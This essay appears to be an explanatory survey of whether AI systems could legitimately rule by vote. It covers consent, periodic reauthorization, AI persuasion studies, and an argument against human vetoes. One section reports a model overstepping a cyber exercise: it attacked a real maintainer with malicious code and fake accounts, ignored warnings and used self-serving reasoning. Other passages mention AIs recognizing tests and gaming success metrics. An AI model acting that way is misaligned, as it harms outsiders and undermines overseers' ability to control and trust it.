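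The American philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished waiving a right from relinquishing it, which makes the disagreement easier to state. You waive a right when you keep it but let someone do what it would otherwise forbid, and you relinquish it when you give it up for good. Feinberg used this distinction in the 1970s to argue that an inalienable right to life is compatible with voluntary euthanasia, because a patient who asks to die waives the right and can change her mind until the last moment.

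If the right to self-government is inalienable in Feinberg's sense, voters can waive it but cannot relinquish it. They could let an AI system make the laws as long as they could resume lawmaking when they liked, but they could not make the arrangement permanent. This distinction does not explain why the right should be inalienable, so anyone who uses it still needs a reason like Mill's.

### From one person to a people

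Even if Nozick was right that a person may sell himself, it does not follow that sixty percent of a country may sell everyone in it. Nozick accepted this, writing that people may choose some things for themselves that no one may choose for another. Mill makes a similar point about husbands and fathers, who in his day often treated their families' affairs as their own. He also calls the phrase "self-government" misleading, because the people who exercise power are not always the people who live under it.

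A vote for permanent AI rule would harm people other than those who chose it, most visibly those who voted no. Hobbes argues that anyone who joined the assembly tacitly agreed to accept the majority's choice, and that anyone who stayed away can submit or remain in a state of war. Rousseau asks how a hundred people who want a master could have the right to vote on behalf of ten who do not. He thinks majority rule must rest on an earlier unanimous agreement. No real country has had one, so this requirement would undermine tax law as well as a vote for AI rule.

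Locke gives a better reason to accept majority decisions. In a passage reprinted in *Of Property and Government*, he says that a community is one body and can move only one way, so it has to go where the majority takes it. Otherwise it could not act or continue as one community. This explains why the losers should pay a tax they voted against, but it does not clearly explain why they should accept a decision that the community will never act together again. Similarly, someone who joins a sailing club agrees to let the majority set the fees, but does not agree to let it commit them to obeying a stranger for life.

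Nozick's *The Tale of the Slave* (1974) raises a doubt about how much the dissenters had to lose. In the story, you are the slave of a brutal master, and your conditions get milder step by step until you have 10,000 masters, who decide by vote what everyone must do and count your vote along with their own. Nozick asks at which step it stopped being the tale of a slave. Someone who cannot find the step may conclude that one vote among thousands is worth very little, and that a citizen gains by trading it for better laws.

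It is plausible that a single voter would lose little power in a permanent transfer of authority to AI systems, but voters together would lose the power to dismiss their government. Each voter would also lose the chance to bring about a dismissal by persuading others, because no number of votes could remove the government after the transfer.

Children are a harder problem for the permissive view, because they have not voted. Rousseau argues that even if a man could give himself away, he could not give away his children. A father may set conditions for their good until they grow up, but their liberty belongs to them. For Rousseau, an absolute government would be legitimate only if every generation could accept or reject it, and it would then no longer be absolute.

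Even Nozick, who would enforce slavery contracts, did not think that they bind the signatories' children. He imagines everyone in his free society using their freedom to contract out of it, and says that the society would start up again when the next generation came of age. If a country unanimously made Landru permanent, it would have adults who had never consented within a year or so, as the first teenagers came of age. Within a century, almost none of its adults would have consented.

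The standard reply is that every constitution binds people who never voted for it. No living American voted for the constitution of 1787, but Americans still have to follow it. Parents also make permanent choices for their children, such as which country to raise them in, and most people think parents have the right to do so.

The reply shows that leaving your children rules they did not choose is not wrong in itself. But people who grow up under an ordinary constitution also inherit a share in the power to change it, which Landru's children would not. The difference is partly one of degree, because some constitutions are very hard to amend and a few contain clauses that no majority may change. Anyone who thinks that permanent rule by an AI would wrong the next generation should probably be uneasy about those clauses too, though a clause that protects elections at least preserves that generation's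 ability to vote on other matters.

### When a democracy votes to end itself

The philosopher Karl Popper called a more general version of the problem the paradox of democracy. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he asks what happens if the majority decides that a tyrant should rule. A person who believes that the majority should always rule has to accept the tyrant, and therefore the end of majority rule, because resisting the tyrant would mean resisting the majority.

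Popper's solution is to define democracy as a set of institutions that let people remove their rulers without bloodshed, rather than as majority rule. Democrats accept majority votes to keep those institutions working, and they need not give any special authority to a vote to destroy them. On this account, the question about Landru is whether the citizens could remove it peacefully.

This removes the contradiction. But Popper wants rulers to be removable because they are often bad, so a strictly procedural critic would have to appeal instead to the losers' equal say in the next vote.

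The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen faced the problem in practice as the Nazi vote grew in Germany. Simon quotes his 1932 answer in *Old Ghosts in the Age of AI*. Kelsen thought that democrats must not defend democracy with dictatorial methods, and should remain faithful to their flag even while the ship goes down. He held that a democracy that maintains itself by force against the will of the majority is no longer a democracy.

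Kelsen was writing about what democrats may do to stop a majority, though he can sound like a supporter of the permissive view. You can agree with him that nobody should use force to prevent a referendum on Landru and still think the referendum would give Landru no right to rule. On that view, the citizens would be free to take their authority back whenever they could.

Karl Loewenstein, a German scholar who had emigrated to the United States, drew the opposite lesson in the 1930s. He thought fascism was more a technique for gaining power than a set of ideas, and that it worked by exploiting the freedoms democracies give everybody. He concluded that democracies should become "militant". Simon lists the main methods as concentrating power in the executive, using emergency powers, and passing laws that restrict speech, assembly and political participation. Recent scholarship that Simon quotes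 generally accepts that a democracy may restrict even its nonviolent enemies if somebody impartial oversees the restrictions. Actual practice varies widely among democracies.

A militant democracy might ban a party that campaigned for permanent AI rule, or keep the question off the ballot. But Loewenstein was worried about leaders who wanted power for themselves, whereas Landru's supporters might be a sincere majority who threaten no one. Officials would also have to decide which proposals amount to abolishing democracy, and they would be tempted to include those that merely threatened their own jobs. Simon notes a similar difficulty with regulating AI, since the governments that would restrict surveillance tools are the ones with free access to them.

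A milder option is to allow the campaign and the vote, but have the courts refuse to enforce any part of the result that stops later voters from repealing it. This would treat the vote as a waiver of self-government in Feinberg's sense, whatever the ballot paper said. Nobody would lose the right to speak or to form a party. This approach would be useless if the AI controlled the courts, or if the country could no longer run itself without the AI.

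### The Enabling Act of 1933

The German Enabling Act is the standard example of a democracy voting to end itself. The parliament, the Reichstag, passed it on 23 March 1933 by 444 votes to 94. The act let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. Because it changed the constitution, two-thirds of all members had to attend, and two-thirds of those present had to vote for it.

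The vote was not free. After a fire in the Reichstag building in February, President Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended freedom of speech and assembly and let the police detain people without charge. The police arrested many Communists, and others went into hiding, so none of the 81 Communist deputies took part. Twenty-six of the 120 Social Democrats were also absent, many for the same reasons. The Nazis had changed the attendance rules so that a boycott could not block the act, and their storm troopers stood inside the opera house where the deputies met. All 94 votes against the act came from Social Democrats.

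The act would have passed even if every missing member had attended and voted no, because the 444 votes in favour were more than two-thirds of the Reichstag's 647 seats. But the Nazis and their nationalist allies held only 340 seats. About a hundred of the votes in favour came from other parties, mainly the Catholic Centre Party. Hitler had made promises to its leaders, and its members could also see the storm troopers. Nobody can say how those members would have voted without the threats.

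For this reason the case does not refute the permissive view. Its defenders require a fair vote, and this one was far from fair. The crimes that followed do not refute the view either, because its defenders do not judge a transfer by its results. The German people never voted on the act themselves, and according to Locke's argument even a free parliament would have had no right to pass it.

The case is more useful as a warning about delegation. Formally, the Reichstag had given its power away only temporarily, since the act was due to expire after four years, or earlier if another government took office. The cabinet was not allowed to use the act to abolish the Reichstag or the upper house, which represented the German states. But by July 1933 the Nazis were the only legal party, and the upper house was abolished within a year. The Reichstag could still have let the act expire in 1937, but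 by then none of its members wanted to, and it voted to extend the act.

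## The view that authorization must be informed and renewed

People who hold the middle view think that voters can give an AI authority, but that it keeps this authority only while the people go on granting it and understand what they are granting. They therefore reject the claim in the numbered argument that one fair vote is enough. Suppose Landru's citizens have the right to dismiss it at any time, but nobody has asked them in fifty years whether they want to, and none of them knows why it makes the laws it does. On the middle view, Landru has probably lost its right to rule. Someone who thinks that a people may waive self-government but never relinquish it could still accept Landru's rule, because the citizens can take their authority back.

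### What Landru's citizens have lost

Slater defends a version of this view with an example about an office. If your assistant orders new furniture without asking, you can feel wronged even if you would have ordered the same desks. If you had told the assistant to make decisions like this, you would not have that complaint, but Slater thinks something would still be missing because you had not made the decision yourself. Landru's citizens are in the same position after their referendum, since nobody has usurped their power but they still don't make the decisions.

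Slater thinks they lack autonomy. Philosophers usually discuss the autonomy of individuals, but nations and indigenous groups are also described as autonomous, and Slater assumes that similar conditions apply to individuals and groups. He relies on the philosopher Ben Colburn's account, in which autonomous people decide for themselves what is valuable and live by that decision, making choices that leave them responsible for how their lives go.

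On this account, autonomy is an ongoing condition that a single decision cannot secure, so Slater concludes that the public's role "cannot be a one-time affair". He also thinks citizens are responsible for a law only if they can recognize it as the result of their own choices and are liable for its consequences. That seems impossible if they know nothing about the law or the reasons for it. If nobody understood Landru's reasoning, citizens could not authorize its laws however often they voted.

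Slater would still let Landru draft laws if the public has some say in its proposals and can find out why Landru chose them over the alternatives. Not everyone has to understand the explanation, since the citizens who do can explain it to the rest.

Losing autonomy does not make an arrangement illegitimate. People often trade some of it away for a salary or a quiet life, and a country might reasonably trade some for much better laws. Slater shows that Landru's citizens lose something valuable, but to show that Landru has no right to rule them, he would need a reason to think that an old or uninformed authorization stops being valid.

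### Authorization as a kind of consent

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, compares authorization with consent, because each makes it permissible for someone to do what would otherwise be wrong. A patient who signs a form without knowing what the surgeon will do has hardly consented to the operation. Lazar thinks authorizing someone to exercise power in secret is similar. Patients and voters can both change their minds, but voters can do so effectively only if they can tell what they have authorized and whether the authorization is still in force.

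Lazar gives the example of a town that decides to appoint a hundred litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. Lazar argues that because nobody can check whether this person is a constable, the order gives you no reason to obey, and the town has failed to create an authority.

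Lazar uses cases like this to derive what he calls the publicity requirement. A reasonably competent citizen must be able to work out whether the people or systems that govern have a right to do so and are following proper procedures. For a computer system, this means finding out which rules it applies, what data it uses, whether it treats similar cases alike, and who gave it the job. Lazar does not ask for a full technical account of the model, or for an explanation of every decision.

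Even a simple explanation can matter a great deal. An automated Australian system known as Robodebt sent thousands of people demands to repay benefits. A class action later revealed that it had been averaging people's incomes, which Lazar says it should not have done. People could understand this flaw without knowing how a neural network works.

Lazar sets a higher standard for systems that act in the people's name, as an AI legislature would. He imagines someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and, by luck, does very well. This person seems less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are good. Likewise, a people governs itself less if it doesn't know why it has the laws it does, even if those laws are excellent.

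The comparison with consent has limits. Lazar admits that authorization is collective and more attenuated than individual consent, and someone who voted against Landru has not consented. Consent also doesn't usually expire just because time passes. If you lend your neighbour a ladder and never ask for it back, she may keep using it. So the comparison supports a right to withdraw authorization at any time more directly than it supports votes on a fixed schedule. The best argument for a schedule is that the population changes, and newcomers had no part in the original authorization.

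### A vote every fifty years

Slater considers a society that votes every fifty years on whether to let an AI, Landru, go on making all policy. He says that if this were enough authorization, rule by AI would be acceptable. He declines to specify how often people must vote, but he says the public needs more than an occasional say, which seems to count against a vote every fifty years.

Simple arithmetic supports his view. Suppose adults are between 18 and 80, with equal numbers at every age, and everyone votes. Just before the next vote, only people over 68 were old enough to vote in the last one. Their ages span 12 of the 62 years of adult life, so they are about 19% of adults. If Landru won the last vote with 60%, only about 12% of the adults it governs ever voted for it.

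| Years between votes | Adults who took part in the last vote, just before the next one | Average number of votes in an adult life |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92% | 12.4 |
| 10 | 84% | 6.2 |
| 25 | 60% | 2.5 |
| 50 | 19% | 1.2 |

With fifty years between votes, about three-quarters of people would get to vote on Landru only once. Someone who turned 18 the day after a vote would be nearly 68 at the next one, and would have spent their whole working life under an AI they had never had a chance to vote on.

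The calculation doesn't show which interval is short enough. With a vote every 25 years, a majority of adults would have taken part in the last one, but a majority has no special significance here, and the 40% who did not take part are the youngest adults. It also matters whether citizens can force an earlier vote. If a petition with enough signatures triggers one, fifty years is only the longest they could go without a vote, and, as Mill's argument suggests, their not petitioning is some evidence that they are content.

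Frequent votes might not be enough either. If voters can only keep Landru or remove it, someone who likes its health policy and hates its policing can't express both views. Elections have this problem too, but parties compete for dissatisfied voters by changing their programmes. A country could create similar competition by letting voters choose every few years among several AI systems with different published programmes. Slater counts voting for representatives as a form of authorization, so he would find it hard to object to this arrangement, as long as voters could understand each system's programme and the reasons for it.

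### What citizens would have to understand

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to arrangements that expect citizens to defer blindly, obeying decisions they cannot control. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she directs this objection at proposals to give power to experts or to small groups of citizens chosen by lot. Ordinary delegation need not be blind in her sense, because people can monitor their representatives and challenge their decisions.

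Lafont does not think it helps if the group resembles the public. Citizens who have studied a question for months may reach conclusions that most people reject, and most people have no reason to adopt them just because people like them did. Landru creates the same difficulty. Slater stipulates that its laws are the ones the public would favour if it were fully informed and had time to deliberate. The actual public is not fully informed, so some of these laws will look wrong to it. Citizens would then have to trust that wiser versions of themselves would approve.

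Slater also draws on Lafont's worry that people with no role in decisions stop following politics. This would be a particular problem for the middle view, because voters might know less at each renewal than at the one before.

Better explanations might solve the problem, depending on why people fail to understand the AI. Rost distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. An AI's reasoning is opaque if people lack the tools to inspect it, or if a company keeps it secret, as with the COMPAS risk scores. Research or a disclosure law might fix this. Reasoning is incomprehensible if people could not follow it even with complete access. A judge's 200-page opinion may be difficult, but a diligent reader can follow it because judge and reader think in broadly the same way. Rost argues that this would not be true of an AI far more capable than any human.

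Rost expects such an AI to be incomprehensible because its advantage would come from thinking in ways that people cannot, and it would lose that advantage if it could use only reasoning that people can follow. On his account, better tools would not make its rule legitimate, and political philosophers would need a new theory of what counts as justifying a law to someone who cannot follow the reasoning behind it.

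This may be too pessimistic, because it is often easier to check an answer than to find it. You can verify a completed sudoku in a minute without knowing how anyone solved it. An AI might discover a tax reform by a method nobody could follow and still show who would pay more, who would pay less, and why the alternatives raise less money. That might satisfy Slater, who wants citizens to know why a policy is better than its rivals.

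It would not entirely satisfy Lazar, who distinguishes justifying a decision from explaining how someone reached it. An AI might give good reasons for a tax reform that have nothing to do with why it chose the reform. People do this too, and some critics say that they often invent their explanations afterwards. Lazar answers that institutions can still show what procedure they followed and what evidence they used. A parliament keeps a record of drafts, amendments and votes, and anyone installing an AI legislature could require a similar record.

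### Trusting an expert's record

Citizens already rely on experts they don't understand. Few airline passengers could explain how a plane stays up, but they board because planes rarely crash. If a good record is enough to justify trusting pilots, it might also be enough to justify trusting Landru.

The philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority fits this reply. As Rost explains it, an authority is legitimate if following its directions helps people do what they already have reason to do. They don't need to understand its reasoning, but they must be able to assess its record for themselves. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimate rule by AI, and thinks it could work where the gap in ability is moderate.

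He thinks an AI's record gets harder to assess as the gap grows. To judge any government's record, people have to estimate what would have happened without it, and an AI that changed the whole economy would leave them little basis for comparison. It could also anticipate how they would measure its success and improve the measurements instead of the results. Eventually, only the AI might be able to tell whether the measurements still captured what people cared about.

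Lazar discusses a medical version of the reply, in which a patient prefers a treatment that works to one that doctors can explain. He accepts this preference but thinks medicine is unusual. Doctors can run trials, patients have other reasons to trust their doctors, and both doctor and patient want the patient to recover. Governments can rarely run trials of a sentencing law. If a judge jails a defendant because software predicts another crime, nobody will find out whether the prediction was right.

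The reply is therefore fairly strong for a benefit formula, which officials can test on some claimants before extending it to the rest, and weak for all legislation at once. Laws also differ from plane journeys because voters impose them on other people. If Landru cuts off support to two thousand families, somebody should be able to tell them why, and saying that it has usually been right is a poor answer even if it is true.

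An AI's record can still help inform a renewal vote. Voters often judge human governments by results without studying the finance ministry's reasoning, so it would be odd to require them to study an AI's. But someone other than the AI has to collect the figures, and the votes must be able to change the arrangement. Rost includes regular reauthorization in the arrangement he examines, but still concludes that authorization becomes nominal when people cannot meaningfully contest what the AI does. He also warns that legislatures might give a successful AI authority over one new subject after another. Voters could approve each step and end up with an arrangement they would have rejected if anyone had proposed it all at once.

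### Who votes, and how large a majority

A bad founding vote does less damage on the middle view than on the permissive view, because later votes can correct it. The founding vote still has to be valid, and the voters cannot settle who is entitled to take part in it, because someone would first have to decide who votes on that question.

Most countries would probably use their existing electoral roll, but governments have changed who can vote on large constitutional questions. In Scotland's 2014 independence referendum, 16- and 17-year-olds could vote, and so could citizens of other EU countries who lived there. In the United Kingdom's 2016 referendum on leaving the EU, 16- and 17-year-olds and most citizens of other EU countries could not vote.

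If authority over people has to come from those people, the vote should include everyone who will live under the AI's laws for long. This is a good argument for including settled foreign residents. It also favours including 16-year-olds, who would live under the AI for longer than any current voter. Frequent renewals make their exclusion less serious, because with a vote every five years, a 16-year-old who missed the first would have a say at 21.

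The case for a simple majority is that it treats both sides equally. If installing the AI requires a 60% vote, 41% of voters can keep human government against the wishes of the other 59%. Rousseau thought that the graver the question, the closer the vote should come to unanimity. His view is more plausible when a mistake is hard to undo. A simple majority seems enough to let an AI set interest rates for five years, but dismissing a parliament should probably require more than 51%.

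Turnout also matters. In a 1979 Scottish referendum, about 52% of voters supported creating an assembly for Scotland, but the law required support from 40% of the whole electorate. Only about 33% of the electorate had voted yes, so the plan failed. Many Scots thought the rule was unfair because it counted people who stayed at home as opponents. But it seems reasonable to require support from more than a third of adults before transferring all legislation to AI systems.

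The middle view also implies that renewing an AI's authority should presumably require the same level of support as granting it. If that authority depends on continuing authorization, it is hard to see why the AI should need 60% support to take office and only 45% to stay. Constitutions, by contrast, often make an arrangement harder to repeal than it was to adopt.

### Whether AI systems could sway the vote

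Many voters would learn about the referendum from AI systems, some of which might come from the company whose product was on the ballot. Several large experiments have measured how much AI can change political opinions.

In December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* in which people talked with a chatbot that promoted one of the candidates in a national election. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that more than 2,300 Americans took part two months before the 2024 presidential election. On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Donald Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

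A shift of 3.9 points is movement on a rating scale, not the percentage of people who changed their vote. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the American conversations seldom changed how anyone planned to vote, and that the effects were weaker but still present a month later. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes, so it is unclear whether the results would apply to a real campaign.

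A referendum on AI rule would resemble a ballot measure more than a presidential race, because few voters would start with a fixed opinion. Scientific American reports that the largest shift in the *Nature* experiments came when 500 people discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. Smithsonian magazine puts that shift at roughly 10 to 14 points.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in the same month, reports three larger experiments. The researchers collected 76,977 responses from adults in the United Kingdom, who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by about 8 percentage points, and one told to use facts and evidence moved it by almost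 11. With one of the models, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

Combining the most persuasive methods would move opinion by an estimated 16 points, and by an estimated 26 points among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of the factual claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point.

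The middle view requires voters to understand what they are authorizing. Campaigns are meant to change people's minds, and a voter who changes her mind after reading good evidence is as free as she was before. But a campaign that won by making hundreds of false claims would not meet the requirement, even if both sides had equal access to the technology and nobody broke a law.

AI can also help voters understand the question. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some Californians a chatbot that drew on the official voter guide to the state's November 2024 referendums, and gave others an ordinary digital guide. People with the chatbot answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. Banning AI from the campaign could therefore leave voters knowing less.

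Opinions matter in a referendum only if people act on them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which an AI tried to get people to sign real petitions. People it tried to persuade were more likely to sign than people who chatted about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already agreed. If voting works in the same way, an AI could swing a referendum by getting one side's supporters to turn out, without changing anyone's mind. But signing a petition takes less effort than voting, and the researchers paid participants to have the conversation.

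The newest evidence suggests that secret persuasion is much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot in their daily lives. For eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36. The researchers estimate that in a vote on the policy, the open conversation would have shifted 21% of votes and the secret campaign about 1%, which is too small to distinguish from no effect.

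The main reason is that people rarely gave the chatbot a chance to raise the subject. Four in ten never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to make it more likely to come up. Those who did usually got a brief remark, which persuaded them much less than a full conversation. They may also have noticed the bias, since the group as a whole rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

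These results are reassuring about ordinary elections, but a vote on Landru would differ in some ways. People would have an obvious reason to ask an AI about it, so the full conversations that are rare in daily life would become common. Velez and colleagues also used a deliberately restrained chatbot that they had not trained to persuade. In an ordinary campaign, the effects of chatbots deployed by opposing sides might partly cancel out. If the most popular systems all gave answers that favored AI rule, whether by their makers' intent or as a result of training, there would be no opposing effect to offset theirs.

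A country could reduce the risk by having outsiders ask the main chatbots the same questions throughout the campaign and publish any change in the answers. Velez and colleagues recommend such audits, since even covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes. The country could also hold a second vote six months after the first. Much of the effect of a few persuasive conversations might have worn off by then, although the persuasion could start again.

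Later votes may be harder to keep free than the founding one. At the founding vote, human politicians still run the country, and many of them will argue for keeping their jobs. After twenty years of Landru, hardly anyone would have experience of governing, and Landru might supply most of the figures voters used to judge it. To make renewal more than a formality, a country would probably have to fund an opposition, including statisticians independent of Landru and politicians ready to take over if it lost.

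## The view that good decisions matter more than consent

People who hold the outcome view judge a ruler by its decisions, so they reject the first premise of the numbered argument, that human control matters because it is legitimate procedure. They can accept rule by AI without a vote, and they would object to an AI that governed badly even if it had won by a landslide. If, after twenty years, the vote on keeping Landru were a formality because nobody else could run the country, that would matter to them only if it made Landru's laws worse.

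The blogger Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), makes the fullest recent case for AI rule on these grounds in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. He argues that humans should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on ethics and revise their values when they find good arguments. He does not want AIs that preserve today's values, because past societies routinely committed terrible wrongs and he doubts that ours is an exception.

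### Virtue, competence and speed

Adelstein expects AIs to surpass people in virtue, competence and speed. Evolution shaped humans without regard for morality, whereas developers can try to build AIs that are honest and compassionate, and he sees no clear limit to how much they could improve these traits. He already finds AI models friendlier than people. He writes that Claude is not coherent enough to be president, but suspects that if it were, he would prefer its decisions to those of most presidents.

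He also expects superintelligent machines to bring problems that humans cannot solve, such as how to stop small groups from destroying civilizations with future technology. Some of these threats may develop faster than people can respond.

This argument depends mostly on virtue, because competence and speed can help a ruler do harm as well as good. Speed also matters for only some decisions. An AI might need to stop a cyberattack within seconds, but a country can and probably should take two years over a pension reform.

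Adelstein guesses that a future built on a reasonable compromise between moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of one built on the correct view, and that the future he expects if humans stay in charge would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. Much of the value at stake would come from using distant parts of space to create vast numbers of happy digital minds, meaning conscious beings that run on computers. Even if these guesses are right, they help little in deciding whether an AI should run the pension system.

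### Six conditions

Adelstein would not hand over yet. He sets six conditions, and would also like an early handoff to be reversible.

| Condition | What Adelstein wants to see first |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that the AI is not secretly scheming, either from good behaviour when it could misbehave or from research that reveals its motives |
| Philosophical aptitude | A real interest in moral truth, and perhaps a verdict from philosophers that it does philosophy better than the best humans |
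| No lock-in | Willingness to go on revising its values |
| Coherence | Fairly stable preferences that change only for good reasons |
| Intelligence | Enough ability for each decision, and an immense lead over humans before it takes most of them |
| Testing | Success at lower-stakes work such as running a company, then a period in which humans consult it on high-stakes decisions |

The voters' approval is not one of these conditions, but somebody has to decide whether an AI has met them, and people will disagree about that. Adelstein expects that even a gradual handoff will involve some definite decisions, such as giving AIs control of the legal system. If a parliament or voters in a referendum make those decisions, the procedure still matters a great deal in practice.

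### Whether present models meet them

A test in July 2026 supports Adelstein's view that current models are not ready. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access and ran without the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations.

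In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The institute's researchers then replayed the attack in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. After 16 edits, it still attacked every time. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

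This is a failure of coherence as well as alignment, so asking an AI about its values may reveal little about how it would govern. The model also reasoned poorly. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. That is a bad sign for a plan that relies on AIs to reason their way to better values.

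Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5, both newer Claude models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, though it usually stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. But the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, so the researchers could not tell whether the models had become better behaved or better at recognizing tests.

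These were all cybersecurity exercises, which may not predict how a model would behave elsewhere. UK AISI also urged caution about the original incident, partly because of how it had designed the test. Adelstein would wait for better systems, and this evidence doesn't refute that position. But it does make it harder to know when systems are good enough, because good behaviour is weaker evidence when a model suspects a test.

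### The case against a human veto

Many people would rather have AIs advise and humans keep a veto. Adelstein agrees that this makes sense for a while, and notes that teams of humans and chess engines could once beat stronger engines playing alone. But he thinks a veto will do harm once AIs are clearly better at deciding, just as Magnus Carlsen would play worse if a beginner could veto his moves.

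He also expects people to block the advice that matters most. They tend to correct the moral mistakes they don't mind correcting, so an AI's most radical advice would concern mistakes they want to keep making. For example, he thinks people would probably ignore an AI that told them to take the suffering of wild animals seriously. Waiting for human approval would also slow everything down.

The chess comparison depends on Carlsen trying to win. A veto is most useful when the adviser's aims might be wrong, and it can be worth having even if the adviser is nearly always right. Suppose humans veto 50 of an AI's proposals. Forty-nine would each have done one unit of good, and the other would have done 100 units of harm. The AI was right in 98% of the disagreements, but the veto still left people 51 units better off. The veto could instead leave people worse off if refusing good advice can also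 be disastrous, as Adelstein thinks it can, or if people let the one terrible proposal through.

People who value self-government have a reason to keep the veto regardless of the sums, because it lets them reject even good laws that they do not want to live under. Adelstein offers them a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and AIs control most of the rest of the universe. This would give supporters of self-government nearly everything at stake in a referendum on Landru.

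### What a vote can do on this view

Rost notes that the philosopher David Estlund calls it a fallacy to infer a right to rule from superior knowledge. Adelstein replies, tentatively, that democratic participation may be valuable only for its results. He points out that few people object to children being unable to vote, and that nobody thinks researchers need approval from people who know nothing about cancer before developing a treatment. The cancer comparison is imperfect, however, because citizens cannot refuse a law the way patients can refuse a treatment.

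On the outcome view, a vote can still be useful. If most citizens reject Landru, they may strike, evade taxes or riot, and the country will be badly governed however good its laws are. A referendum shows whether people will cooperate, and losing a fair vote may persuade opponents to accept the result. But the vote does not create the right to rule. In Slater's story, Landru's proposals were far better than the politicians' long before the referendum, so on this view it already had the stronger claim to rule.

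Adelstein describes a possible deal in which rival groups let AIs decide because each group thinks the AIs will agree with it. Vegans and cattle farmers might both vote for Landru for this reason. At least one side would be mistaken, which would concern anyone who thinks authorization must be informed. On the outcome view, the mistake matters only if the disappointed side causes problems afterwards.

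The view is hardest to accept when an AI seizes power without consent. If the AI then governs better than anyone else could, on a pure outcome view it has the right to rule. Adelstein does not propose this, and he could say that an AI willing to stage a coup would fail his alignment condition. That is a good reason to expect it to govern badly, but a pure outcome theorist could not object if it governed well anyway.

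Adelstein also argues that AI rule could be justified even if democracy matters in itself. He estimates that it could benefit billions of digital minds for each human who loses a say, and thinks this would outweigh the loss. But doing the right thing does not always give you a right to what you took. If you take your neighbour's car without asking to get an injured child to hospital, you may have acted well, but you do not become the car's owner.

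### Votes for digital minds

Adelstein also argues, independently of the outcome view, that if digital minds have interests that matter morally, liberal principles support giving them political rights. Because these minds could become extremely numerous, they would eventually cast most of the votes. AIs would then make nearly all decisions, even though no human had lost the right to vote. In a podcast with Forethought, the research organization where he was a visiting scholar, he also discussed elected AI representatives, including a "President Claude".

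Suppose a country with 50 million human voters gives the vote to 450 million digital minds, leaving humans with a tenth of the votes. If the digital minds split 52–48, a united human vote could decide the result. If they all voted alike, humans could never outvote them. Either way, each citizen would have an equal say, so people who oppose AI rule for taking that away could not object on those grounds.

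Critics could question whether having interests entitles a being to vote. A country can take children's welfare seriously without letting them vote, as Adelstein's own example suggests, though children eventually get the vote. It is unclear whether digital minds would be conscious. Adelstein thinks even a small chance is enough to make them most of the conscious beings we should expect in the future. That is a good reason not to mistreat them, but a weaker reason to give them control of elections, because humans would have given up control of their country to machines with nothing at stake if digital minds turned out to feel nothing.

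Equal suffrage is also hard to reconcile with the six conditions. Nobody has to be virtuous or good at philosophy to vote, so if digital minds deserve the vote because they have interests, the foolish and cruel ones deserve it too. An argument for giving it only to the wise ones would no longer rest on equality. Adelstein would avoid the problem by tightly regulating which AIs anyone may create.

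The most serious problem is that somebody has to make the digital minds that vote. One reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that powerful people would mass-produce them to vote in those people's interests. In a country with 50 million human voters, a company that ran 60 million copies of one model could outvote all the humans. Parents also create voters, but they do so slowly, and their children often disagree with them.

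Adelstein replied that AIs controlled by a company would presumably not be virtuous, so he would not want them in charge. The reader answered that a company could make them virtuous until they had the vote and then rewrite them. This seems right, and being virtuous beforehand would not protect them from being rewritten. Adelstein's essay suggests letting AIs from several companies take over only if they agree on a plan, but the reader thought a few conspirators could manipulate them all.

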